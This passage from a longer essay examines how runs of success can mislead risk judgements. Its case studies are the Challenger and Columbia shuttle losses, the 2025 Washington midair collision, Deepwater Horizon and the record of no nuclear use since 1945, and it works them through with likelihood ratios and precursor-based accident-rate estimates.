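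Some engineers were growing more worried. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president that if the 51-B failure happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. In their slides, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake.

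### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a teleconference with NASA. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from participants' testimony.

Boisjoly argued that cold rubber is hard and slow to move, so sealing the gap with it was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The grease he had seen between the rings from 51-C was black like coal. Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed ring followed the metal as the gap opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

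NASA's managers had reasonable grounds to question whether temperature was the cause. Gas had got past the O-rings on flight 61-A at 75°F. Test motors had fired at temperatures as low as 40°F, and a ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, though these used a test device rather than a real joint. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

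Mulloy also appealed to the record. He later explained his remarks by saying that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after NASA had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. But all 24 flights had been at 53°F or warmer. They would have succeeded even if the joint was certain to fail at 31°F, just as Russell's chicken would have been fed whether or not the farmer meant to kill it.

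Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. The officials who gave the final approval testified that they had never heard of the objection.

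Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, "and we were unable to do that". No such proof was possible. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, observed during Boisjoly's testimony that five of the joints held the next morning. Anyone who had predicted that they would all fail would have been wrong. Once the burden of proof had switched, only near-certainty of disaster could outweigh a clean record, and even a one-in-three risk would not have been enough.

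### The flights missing from the graph

When Thiokol and NASA looked for a link between temperature and damage, they plotted only the seven flights with damaged field joints. They left out the undamaged flights because they wrongly thought those contributed no information. Plotted against temperature, the damage on the seven flights formed a rough U shape, with 51-C at the cold end and 61-A at the warm end, so temperature seemed to make no difference.

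When every flight is included, damage was clearly more common at low temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights with recovered boosters would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but the trend doesn't depend on exactly where the line is drawn.

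In *Challenger*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Waterloo, Cherry wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete graph correctly if there had been one incident of damage on flight 61-A instead of two. The graph's U shape depended heavily on that flight.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the 23 flights to estimate the risk NASA could have calculated the night before the Challenger launch. They fitted logistic regressions, which model how the chance of O-ring damage changes with temperature, and then estimated how often damage would lead to catastrophe. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints had warmed to 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The National Academies committee included a worked analysis of the same O-ring data in its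 report as an example of what NASA could have done.

The 13% needs some caution, because it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Boisjoly's fear was that the joint would behave differently in such cold, in which case no curve fitted to warmer flights could be trusted to give the right answer. But the calculation used only data that NASA already had, and it found a large risk in a record with no catastrophes. The information came from the damaged rings, which were precursors. (Statistical methods for using precursors come up again with airliners.)

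If the 13% figure is right, *Challenger* had an 87% chance of surviving. Its survival would have favoured "safe in the cold" over "13% risk in the cold" by only 1.15 to 1. But managers would then have had a successful launch at 31°F in their database, and their next argument about temperature would have started from that success.

### What twenty-four successes could rule out

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight at around 1 in 100, while management estimated it at around 1 in 100,000. He calculated that at management's figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one Shuttle.

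The launch record could do little to settle this, as the chance of 24 successes in a row shows:

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 successes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

After twenty-four successful launches, the likelihood ratio of management's figure to the engineers' was 1.27. An observer who initially thought the two equally probable should have given management's figure a probability of 56% by January 1986. Reaching a ratio of 20 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss. NASA flew nine times in 1985, its busiest year up to then, and at that rate 300 flights would have taken 33 years.

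Feynman compared the reasoning at NASA to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger "is little comfort for the next". If someone doesn't know whether a revolver is empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, one harmless pull of the trigger favours "empty" by 1.2 to 1. Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights supported management's figure only slightly more strongly than that.

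Since the record was such weak evidence, any estimate of the risk depended almost entirely on the prior. Earlier rocket flights were a good source for one. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Adding the Shuttle's 48 successful booster firings barely changes that rate. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible. Each Shuttle flight used two boosters, which doubles the risk.

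NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials rejected the history of other rockets as evidence while citing their own history of success. The agency disliked such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

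Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the Shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000.

The record was stronger evidence against very high risks. Twenty-four straight successes were almost ten times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 10. Someone who counted only launches would have had good reason to dismiss 1 in 10, but that now looks like a mistake. Near the end of the programme, Hamlin and colleagues at NASA applied the agency's modern risk model to the Shuttle's flight history in *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight* (2011). They estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for both the first flights and *Challenger*'s last, and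 about 1 in 90 for the final flights.

If the model's figures are right, NASA was lucky to get through 24 launches, and that luck made the Shuttle look safer than it was. The figures do benefit from hindsight. The model gives weight to joint failure and debris partly because they later destroyed two Shuttles, and in 1985 nobody could have known which of the many possible failures deserved that weight. But an analyst at the time did know that inspectors had found erosion, leaks or signs of heat at the O-rings after 14 of the 24 flights, which was a reason to doubt that a clean record meant the Shuttle was safe.

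### How success can make the next flight more dangerous

So far the launches have been weak evidence. They may also have made the Shuttle more dangerous by changing how people behaved.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal a departure from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. The first eroded ring was a departure from the design. Engineers studied it, found a reason to think it tolerable, and wrote that reason into the paperwork for the next flight. When worse damage turned up, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each step looked small and followed the usual procedures, and in Vaughan's view the people taking the steps sincerely believed they were being careful. (Writers have since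 borrowed her phrase for hospitals, oil rigs and AI.)

At the Commission's hearings, one member, Robert Hotz, described the same pattern to Mulloy. He said NASA had set a limit on erosion, then seen more erosion than the limit allowed, and decided it could tolerate that too. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that had never sealed.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, focus on changes to the system itself. Engineers build in safety margins because they are unsure what a machine will have to withstand. After a run of successes, managers start to see some of the margin as waste and trim it to save money or get more performance. If the next flights also succeed, they trim again. Starbuck and Milliken argue that this fine-tuning gradually lowers the chance of success and continues until there is a serious failure, because managers take each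 success as a sign that there is still margin to spare.

Fine-tuning raises the machine's hazard rate, whereas normalization may leave it unchanged while people grow less worried and put off repairs.

Feynman found that officials had loosened the certification rule for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine NASA wanted to certify. Then turbine blades began to crack, the first of them at 1,375 seconds of full-power running. Officials set the limit for all blades at 1,375 seconds, which gave up the factor of two and let blades run for as long as the first one had taken to crack. Later they proposed to keep the record clean by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed", Feynman wrote. Meanwhile, NASA planned to run the engines at 109% of their rated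 power instead of 104% to lift heavier payloads.

He found no such decline in standards in the Shuttle's flight software, where an independent group tried to break each new version and treated every error as serious. Even there, managers had begun to suggest cutting the expensive tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

The overall danger may not have risen from launch to launch. Hamlin and her colleagues estimate that it stayed about level through the first 25 flights. The best documented increase, in O-ring damage, followed a stronger leak test that NASA had introduced to make the joints safer. So the successes probably did most of their harm by delaying a redesign and by making a launch at 31°F seem like a modest step beyond experience. The danger that morning was much higher than on a warm one, and managers cited the clean record among their reasons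 for going ahead.

### Experiments on near misses

A single disaster can't show that near misses generally make people bolder, because historians study it knowing how it ended. Dillon and Tinsley tested the idea with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one study, participants including NASA staff and students assessed the manager of a fictional uncrewed space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in some versions the mission succeeded, in others it failed, and in others only luck kept a problem from destroying it. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed.

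In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to choose whether to drive on or wait as a dust storm approached. All of them were told how likely a storm was to wreck the rover. Those who also learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses changed how dangerous a given probability felt more than they changed people's estimate of the probability. One could still defend the bolder drivers, since hearing that several rovers survived a supposedly very dangerous storm may be a reason to suspect that the stated danger is too high. But if Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is right, a lower estimate of the risk is only part of the effect of a run of lucky escapes, and correcting the estimate would not fully undo that effect.

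The participants had nothing at stake in their choices about an imaginary rover, and none of them had colleagues sending alarmed memos. The experiments support one part of Vaughan's account, that a lucky escape makes people more willing to take risks. They don't show that this was the deciding factor in January 1986.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Vaughan's most disputed claim is that the managers were not knowingly breaking rules or gambling with lives. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that her emphasis on culture gives too little weight to power. On his reading, managers who wanted to launch overruled engineers who didn't.

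There is testimony for both sides. Mulloy maintained that launching in the cold violated no launch criterion, and nobody showed him a criterion for joint temperature. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued to him that night that the booster was not qualified below 40°F. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers in Houston, who never heard about this one. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", which is much closer to Perrow's account than to Vaughan's. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as charging that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

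An engineer in NASA project management took the other side in a letter that the Los Angeles Times printed under the title *Challenger Disaster*. "We did deceive ourselves," he wrote, by accepting each past success as proof that all was well.

The disagreement affects what would have helped. If people sincerely misread the record, a correct graph of damage against temperature might have stopped the launch. If managers had already decided to launch because of the schedule, the record was mostly an excuse, and they would have found another one. The two accounts can also be combined. Over years of honest rationalising, people had written a stack of documents calling erosion acceptable, and anyone who needed a reason to launch could cite them.

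Another difficulty with "normalization of deviance" is that it is easiest to recognise after an accident. Relaxing a standard is sometimes right, because designers working without data may set it too strictly. But there were signs before the accident that the O-ring decisions were poor. The erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood, and it had already exceeded its predicted maximum. Feynman argued that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

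### Foam and the loss of *Columbia*

NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights in 1988. It then flew 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, a much better record than the first. If the risk were 1 in 20 per flight, the chance of 87 straight successes would be only about 1%, so by the end of 2002 an observer could more or less rule out a risk that high, provided the Shuttle had stayed the same. But the observer still couldn't tell from the record whether the Shuttle's safety was excellent or only fair, because 87 straight successes were only 2.4 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 100.

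Another precursor had been present since the beginning. During launch, pieces of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's large external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. The original specifications did not allow this. But the orbiter kept coming back with nothing worse than damaged heat-shield tiles, which technicians could replace, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. After *Challenger*, the agency did commission a study of the tiles. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that in 1988 the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some of the astronauts were already worried about them.

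The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The most worrying source was the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front of the tank, which had shed large pieces on at least six earlier flights. In the latest case, in October 2002, a piece struck one of the boosters, and NASA assigned someone to investigate but kept launching.

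Those six flights were the relevant record, but they were weak evidence of safety. Six safe outcomes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 39% per flight. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of the ramp hit the leading edge of its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not get them. The managers did not believe foam could seriously damage the wing there. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. The orbiter broke up over Texas, and its crew of seven died.

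That July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel from a Shuttle wing, at about the speed of the original impact. The foam made a hole roughly sixteen inches across.

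## Sixteen years without a major US airline crash: the Washington collision of 2025

The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years. US airlines make that many flights in less than ten minutes, so a clean record is much stronger evidence of safety for them than it was for the Shuttle.

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. US passenger airlines then went almost sixteen years without another major crash, although one passenger died in an accident in 2018 and another in 2019. The run ended on 29 January 2025, when American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

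### The collision

The jet was approaching runway 1, the airport's main runway, in the dark. To make room for departures, the controller asked its crew to circle to the shorter runway 33, which pilots approach from across the Potomac. The captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to", then accepted the request.

Helicopter Route 4 followed the river's east bank underneath that approach, with a maximum altitude there of 200 feet. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. The Black Hawk was also too high, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, because several small errors, each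 within its permitted tolerance, added up.

The main protection was the helicopter crew's eyesight. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told them about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", which meant he would take responsibility for avoiding it. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, and he was probably looking at the wrong one. Radio interference had cut the word "circling" out of the controller's first message. When the controller later told the crew to pass behind the jet, the helicopter's own radio was transmitting, which blocked the instruction.

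The jet's collision-warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It can also order pilots to climb or descend, but its designers turned off those orders below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alarms near airports.

### A fixed route under changing traffic

Route 4 had not moved while the airport's traffic changed. When officials reviewed the airport's arrival limits in 2014, airlines were flying some small regional jets and turboprops there that could use the shorter runways. Airlines later switched to larger aircraft, many of which could not use those runways, so more flights had to share the main runway. Controllers kept traffic moving by sending some arrivals to runway 33.

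In May 2023 the facility that hands arriving flights to the tower asked to cut the good-weather limit on runway 1 from 36 arrivals an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". San Diego, which has a similar runway layout, accepted 24 an hour.

When the airport was landing planes to the north, the share of arrivals that controllers sent to runway 33 fell from 8.0% in 2019 to 6.6% in 2024, so this was not simply a case of growing exposure at the crossing. Changes in how people worked are better documented. One controller often handled both helicopters and airplanes, and on the day of the accident the tower had staffed the two jobs separately for only about 80 minutes. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the jobs. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes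 requested visual separation before he could see the other aircraft, expecting to spot it 15 or 20 seconds later.

Close passes that ended safely could look like proof that the arrangement worked, as shuttle flights that returned safely with damaged O-rings had at NASA. The NTSB found that long reliance on visual separation had caused "a drift in operating practices" that made a collision more likely.

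### The near-miss record

The NTSB obtained counts of how often commercial airplanes and helicopters came close together near the airport. The counts cover October 2021 to December 2024, when the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings, and include only events that met both distance limits.

| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Events | Events per year | Share of takeoffs and landings |
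|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 4,681 | 1.6% |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 65 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 26 | 0.009% |

The events in the last two rows are also part of the first row's total. Nearly all involved an airplane on its way in to land, including every one of the 85. (The report prints the last percentage as 0.004%, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%.)

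Most of these encounters probably broke no rules. Controllers normally had to keep such aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, but no minimum distance applied once a pilot had accepted visual separation. The radar data don't show which pilots had accepted it.

The counts are also some evidence that the separation usually worked. The 1,500-by-200-foot band is about a quarter as wide and half as tall as the widest band. If aircraft had passed one another at random, about one encounter in eight, or roughly 1,900, would have fallen inside it. Only 85 did, so the routes, controllers and pilots were preventing most of the closest passes.

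After an accident, it is easy to find an alarming number that nobody had a special reason to look at before. Someone comparing airports in 2024 might well have used a different measure, the rate at which collision-warning systems ordered pilots to climb or descend. National had 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a nationwide average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the systems did not give these orders to planes descending below 900 feet, so the measure missed the part of the approach that crossed Route 4.

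The controllers' warnings are harder to dismiss as hindsight. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers recommended moving or eliminating that section of Route 4, and they repeated the advice in later years. They also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for movements on the ground.

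### Turning near misses into an accident rate

Analysts can estimate the rate of an accident that has not happened yet by working from its precursors. They sort the precursors into kinds that don't overlap, count how often each kind occurs, and estimate the chance that one of that kind becomes an accident. The expected number of accidents per year is then

λ = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

where n₁ is the yearly number of precursors of the first kind and p₁ is the conditional probability that one of them ends in an accident.

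The table starts from the 85 closest encounters, which happened at a rate of about 26 a year. Nobody knows the probability that such an encounter ends in a collision, so the table uses three possible values. The last column assumes that these encounters had been equally common since the Colgan crash.

| Chance that a close encounter becomes a collision | Expected time between collisions | Chance of 16 years without one |
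|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 years | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 years | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 380 years | 96% |

The clean record nearly rules out 1 in 100, but it gives little evidence for choosing between the other two values, even though one implies ten times as many collisions as the other.

Counting precursors improves the estimate only if the conditional probability comes from somewhere other than the same record. Sixteen years would contain about 420 close encounters, none of which ended in a collision, so the surgeons' rule of three gives a ceiling of 3 in 420, or 1 in 140, on the probability that an encounter ends in one. Multiplying 1 in 140 by 26 encounters a year gives a ceiling of 3 collisions in 16 years. The rule of three gives the same ceiling for sixteen quiet years without any information about near misses, because the number of encounters cancels out.

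One way to estimate the share of encounters that would end in collision is from geometry. Suppose the two aircraft collide if their centres pass within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically, which is roughly right for a regional jet and a Black Hawk. If the 85 encounters were spread at random across their band of separations and nobody took evasive action, about 1 in 230 would be a collision. That implies a collision every nine years. The interval rises to about 88 years if the pilots avoid nine out of ten collisions, and to about 18 years if they avoid only half.

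The Army instructor's habit matters here because pilots who claim to see aircraft they haven't yet seen will avoid fewer collisions, even though the number of close encounters might not change. If that number stayed steady, an analyst using an old estimate of the chance that a close encounter ends in a collision would wrongly conclude that the risk had not changed.

The 15,129 milder encounters can matter as well as the 85 closest. If each of the 85 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a collision and each of the others had a 1 in a million chance, we would expect one collision every 32 years, with most of the risk coming from the closest encounters. If the chance for the others was 1 in 100,000, we would expect one every 14 years, with most of the risk coming from encounters that looked harmless. I don't see how anyone could tell a 1 in a million chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance by watching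 the airport.

The calculation cannot give a reliable accident rate, but it shows that a collision every few decades was consistent with both the encounters and the clean record, which was a good reason to study the crossing before the accident. Historians disagree about nuclear near misses for a similar reason, since nobody can measure how likely each one was to end in war.

### When the reporting changes

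The method also needs a count that means the same thing from year to year. Radar counts come close to this, but most safety offices rely at least partly on what people choose to report. The NTSB compared the reporting systems that might have recorded close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Close calls per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 17.9 |
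| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
| NASA's public database of voluntary reports | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 |

If an analyst assumed one collision for every 1,000 reported close calls, she would estimate a collision every 56 years from the airline pilots' reports, one every 1,100 years from NASA's database, and none from the Army's reports. In practice, she would need a different ratio for each source, because people report different kinds of events to each.

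Trends in reported close calls are no more reliable. Suppose pilots report one close call in five, and a safety campaign persuades them to report two in five. The count doubles although the flying is just as safe. If staff become afraid to report, the count falls and the airport looks safer. Some FAA employees told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist, who would speak only after retiring, described events that people were required to report but didn't. The FAA also stopped adding to its public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

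People can also discard good data when they review it. An automated FAA system that ranks encounters by risk flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as near midair collisions.

### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB named as probable causes the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors. It found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had missed several chances to identify the danger, and FAA officials acknowledged at a hearing that they had missed the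 signs.

The report makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two would directly improve precursor counts. The FAA should adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters, and it should promptly notify operators when their aircraft are involved in a near miss. At the time, a helicopter crew could trigger a warning in an airliner without ever finding out about it.

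Other recommendations aim to prevent encounters or make them less dangerous. The NTSB wants helicopter routes to be vertically separated from approach paths, and it wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. In a simulation of the accident, such a system warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The equipment might greatly reduce the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, but the number of encounters could stay the same, so analysts would have to recalculate a precursor estimate after it was installed.

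The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and lowered the arrival limit to 30 an hour. A year later it stopped relying mainly on pilots' eyesight to separate airplanes from helicopters near major airports, according to Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026). Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that congressional leaders agreed in November 2026 to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft but had not yet settled the rules for military ones.

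### The national average was right

People who took comfort from the sixteen years were right that flying in general had become safer. In the sixteen years before the Colgan crash, US airlines had at least ten crashes that each killed more than ten people, not counting the hijackings of September 2001. Airlines flew a broadly similar amount in the two periods. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of sixteen years without such a crash would have been e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the risk had fallen to a tenth of its old level, the chance would have been 37%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a tenfold fall over no change is therefore about 8,000, which is stronger evidence than the Shuttle's 24 launches could have provided.

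The collision barely changes that conclusion. One major crash in sixteen years is still far fewer than ten.

But a national record is mainly evidence about average risk. Suppose US airlines made about nine million flights a year, or 144 million in sixteen years. By the rule of three, the risk of a major crash would be no more than about 1 in 48 million flights. Suppose also that National Airport had a 1 in 50 chance each year of a collision between an airliner and a helicopter. It handles about 145,000 commercial landings a year, so the risk per landing would be about 1 in 7 million, more than six times the national upper limit. But this collision risk would add only 1 in 450 million to the average across all nine million flights.

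The airport's own record wouldn't have revealed the problem either. At a hazard of 1 in 50 a year, the airport would have had a 73% chance of going sixteen years without a collision. The national record pools hundreds of airports, but this adds evidence only if they all have the same hazard, like Jewell's identical systems. Most airports had no helicopter route 75 feet below a landing path, so their safe landings provided almost no evidence about the one that did.

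A passenger choosing between flying and driving could reasonably use the average risk of flying, but the FAA officials who decided where helicopters could fly needed to know the risk at that crossing.

### Deepwater Horizon's seven years without a lost-time injury

The accident record at National Airport at least counted the right kind of event. But the record celebrated on the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, instead counted lost-time injuries, which are injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, visited partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without one. That evening gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died.

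Lost-time injuries on a rig mostly come from falls, dropped loads and crushed hands, so seven years without one is reasonable evidence that the crew handled those dangers well. A blowout happens when the crew loses control of the pressure in the well, and workers who are careful to avoid falls can still misjudge that pressure.

The executives could have replied that careful crews tend to be careful about everything. That may be partly true, but it is a separate assumption that needs evidence that rigs with fewer injuries also have fewer blowouts. A long streak without injuries can also discourage people from reporting the one that would end it.

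Even seven years without a blowout would have been too short a record to rule out a hazard of, say, 1 in 100 a year. The useful warning signs were events in the well itself, such as "kicks", when oil, gas or water pushes into the well unexpectedly. The same well had a kick on 8 March 2010, and the crew took about half an hour to notice it, but it didn't end the streak because nobody lost work time to injury.

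## Nuclear weapons unused in war since 1945

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and in August 2026 that record reached 81 years. It is five times as long as the sixteen quiet years in US aviation, but it comes from only one world, whereas the aviation record covers well over a hundred million flights.

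The record covers only use in war. Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices in tests, and American bombers have crashed with nuclear weapons aboard. As at the Key Bridge, there have been precursors to a catastrophe even though the record doesn't contain one. They include false alarms and armed confrontations that might have ended in a nuclear attack.

### What has changed since Nagasaki

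In 1945 one country had nuclear weapons. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The world's stock peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. It had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

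Leaders also have less time to think. A bomber took hours to reach its target, but a missile takes half an hour or less. By the late 1970s both superpowers were under pressure to fire their own missiles as soon as sensors reported an attack, before the incoming warheads could destroy them. This practice is called launch on warning. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert.

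From 1972 a series of treaties limited the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals. The last, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty had lost part of its protection years before it expired.

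Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Washington never answered, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, 2026). The Trump administration wanted a treaty that included China, and China refused because its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

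The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. SIPRI's summary of their chapter, also titled *World nuclear forces* (2026), adds that several states are lowering their threshold for using the weapons. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

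It is hard to show that decades without nuclear war caused the recent nuclear build-up. NASA's managers cited past successes when they relaxed their limits. US officials, by contrast, argued that a treaty without China would leave the country less safe. Fear has sometimes reduced the danger. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who don't remember such a crisis may take less care, but that is a guess, and rivalry alone could explain the build-up.

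### What 81 quiet years can rule out

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. His deadline passed in 1970. For forecasts without a deadline, we can ask how probable 81 quiet years would be at different constant chances of nuclear use:

| Chance of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
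|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 1 in 300 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

Anyone who put the average chance of nuclear use in war at 10% a year was almost certainly wrong, because going this long without it is more than 2,000 times as likely at 1% a year as at 10%. But it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who thought those two rates equally probable in 1945 should still give the 1% rate a probability of about 32%. Raising that ratio from two to 20 would take about 330 years without nuclear use in all, lasting until the 2270s.

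Over an 85-year life, a person would face a 57% chance of seeing nuclear weapons used if the annual risk were 1%, and an 8% chance if it were 0.1%.

### Why no single curve fits

The previous table assumes a constant hazard, which few people believe. The next table uses the θ·g(t) model to convert the 81 years into present-level years under four plausible shapes for the hazard. The last column is one divided by the number of present-level years, with a = 1 and b = 0 as for the chemical plant.

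| What the hazard is assumed to follow | Present-level years | Predictive hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is constant) | 81 | 1.2% a year |
| The number of warheads | about 200 | 0.5% a year |
| The number of nuclear-armed states | about 58 | 1.7% a year |
| The number of pairs of such states | about 45 | 2.2% a year |

(The warhead row uses rough estimates of past stockpiles. The other two count Israel from 1967, India from its first test in 1974 and Pakistan from its tests in 1998.)

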